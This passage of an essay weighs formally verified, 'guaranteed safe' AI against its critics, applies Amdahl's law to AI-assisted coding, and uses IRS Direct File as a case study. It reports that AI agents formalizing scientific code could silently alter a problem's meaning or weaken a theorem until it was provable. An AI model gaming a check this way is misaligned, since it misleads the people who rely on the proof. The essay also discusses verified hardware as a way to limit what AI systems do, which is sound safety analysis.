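Nora Ammann, who supports the guaranteed-safe approach, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She attributes some of the criticism to misunderstandings of the proposal and the rest to real disagreements and to facts nobody yet knows. She thinks the approach is worth pursuing despite its limits. She defends only this use of formal methods, so a reader could reject her case and still want verified networks and tax software.

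Funders have moved partly towards nearer-term goals. *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, from the British government agency ARIA, divides the agency's programme between long-term work on the foundations of formal methods and projects that apply today's AI to real problems. ARIA hopes for quantitative guarantees about systems such as software that controls physical machinery. Such guarantees could let AI work where a person now has to supervise every step.

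### Replacing the AI system with a program

If it worked, Tegmark's idea of extracting what neural networks have learned as code, and running only that code, would eliminate many of these problems. Hatfield-Dodds is glad to have AI write verified tools, but he denies that this can replace research on making capable AI safe. He has two objections.

The first is that written software won't outperform machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is best. People should use programs wherever they do better, but some tasks will still need models, and somebody has to deal with the risks of using them. The evidence so far fits his prediction. Programs have beaten models' direct answers on tax returns, but no one has written an ordinary program that can replace a large language model in conversation.

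His other objection is that tools easily become agents. Suppose a company releases an AI system that only answers questions. With a few lines of code, a customer can connect it to a robot, repeatedly ask it what the robot should do next, and have the robot carry out each answer automatically. The combined system then acts in the world on its own.

Omohundro replied that nobody has to give up machine learning. He argued that people could restrict an AI system to accepting formal problems and returning solutions with proofs, and that this would be enough for any problem they want solved. But much of what people ask of AI systems, such as comforting a friend or judging a witness, can't be stated as a formal problem.

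He takes the point about agents more seriously. He says governments could regulate trillion-dollar data centres if powerful AI needed them, but models small enough to run on a phone may also become dangerous. He proposes verifying the hardware that AI runs on so that people can limit what the AI does. He eventually wants every AI system to operate within a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before then carries the highest risk. Getting every country and company to join would require far more than software.

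### What slows a project down when code is cheap

Even if Drexler and Chlipala are right about the value of software, cheap code may not produce much more of it. Computer architects have a formula for this, called *Amdahl's law*. If a share *s* of a project becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose programmers spend 30% of a project writing code, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project now takes 0.70 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, so it is 1.37 times as fast. A two-year project would take about 17.5 months. Even if writing code took no time, the project would be only 1.43 times as fast.

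Measurements of AI's effects on programmers show a similar gap. He et al. reported in July 2026 that pull requests, which are proposed code changes that still need approval, had risen to 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also counted releases, the versions of a program that developers make available to users. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases by only 30%.

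These two figures are roughly what Amdahl's law would predict if coding made up 36% of the work, since making 36% of a project 2.8 times faster makes the whole project 1.3 times faster. This comparison is rough because the 180% is the highest figure in the study, and developers may have put some of the extra code into bigger releases instead of more frequent ones.

Verification also matters to this calculation. If testing and review take another 30% of the project and proof checkers make that part ten times faster as well, the project would take 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time and be almost 2.2 times as fast. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes this case from experience. It describes how a researcher concluded by 1992 that software development was "the central bottleneck", even in hardware projects, and how one specialist later used a fleet of AI agents whose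 mathematical claims all went through a proof checker. Its main finding is that verification stops being an overhead at this speed, because without it nobody could use so much code. The paper does not claim that others would get the same results, and few organisations employ such a specialist.

The remaining 40% consists largely of deciding what the software should do. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a difficult modern proof, expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of the key theorem into Lean. The paper also reports that verified software often needs three to ten lines of proof for every line of code, so a 10,000-line tax program could need up to 100,000 lines of proof. AI can write that proof and a checker can verify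 it, but neither can confirm that the theorem correctly describes what the software should do.

AI agents still do badly at formalizing software without precise guidance from experts. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) had agents translate scientific software into Lean under different conditions. Compiler error messages mostly helped agents fix syntax and find existing theorems. The biggest improvement came when experts stated exactly what the numbers represented, which assumptions were allowed, and how the code had to correspond to the mathematics. Without these statements, agents could silently change the meaning of a problem or weaken a theorem until they could prove it.

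Thomas Gorissen sees the same shift in legal software. In *Why have a rules-as-code programming language now that AI solved coding?*, he argues that a model can now draft a tax rule as code in seconds, so the limit is how fast people can audit it. Python programmers can read a rule written in Python, but the regulator who issued it can't. Gorissen promotes L4, a language for writing a legal duty, its deadline and the consequence of breaking it in terms close to the original text. He gives no measurements of whether lawyers audit L4 faster. That would be worth testing because, by Amdahl's law, speeding up audits now saves more time than speeding up coding.

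### Direct File and the limits that software cannot remove

The IRS's Direct File, which let people file their federal tax returns online for free, shows how technical and political limits can affect the same project. It cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. About 140,000 people in 12 states used it in 2024, its first season, and nearly 300,000 people in 25 states filed with it the next year.

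Direct File had a technical limit because it worked only for fairly simple returns. Nobody who itemised deductions could use it, so it never had to calculate the cap on the state tax deduction. AI could probably have helped extend it. Han and colleagues' generated program covers 26 forms, and an office that checked and corrected such code might have opened Direct File to many more taxpayers within a season.

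Politics delayed the service for much longer than programming did. In 2002, a group of tax software companies agreed to offer free filing to some taxpayers, and the IRS promised not to compete with them. That promise lasted until 2019, and until then, being able to write filing software faster would have made no difference.

The service also ended for political reasons. In November 2025, the IRS told participating states that Direct File would not be available for the 2026 season. Trump administration officials argued that too few people had used it and that private companies could handle tax filing better. Lowering the program's cost would have weakened any complaint about cost, and accepting more types of returns might have attracted more users, but neither change would have answered the objection that the government should leave tax filing to private companies.

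The IRS had published much of Direct File's code earlier in 2025, so anyone can copy or improve the code, or try to prove properties of it. But only the government can offer Direct File to taxpayers as an official service again.
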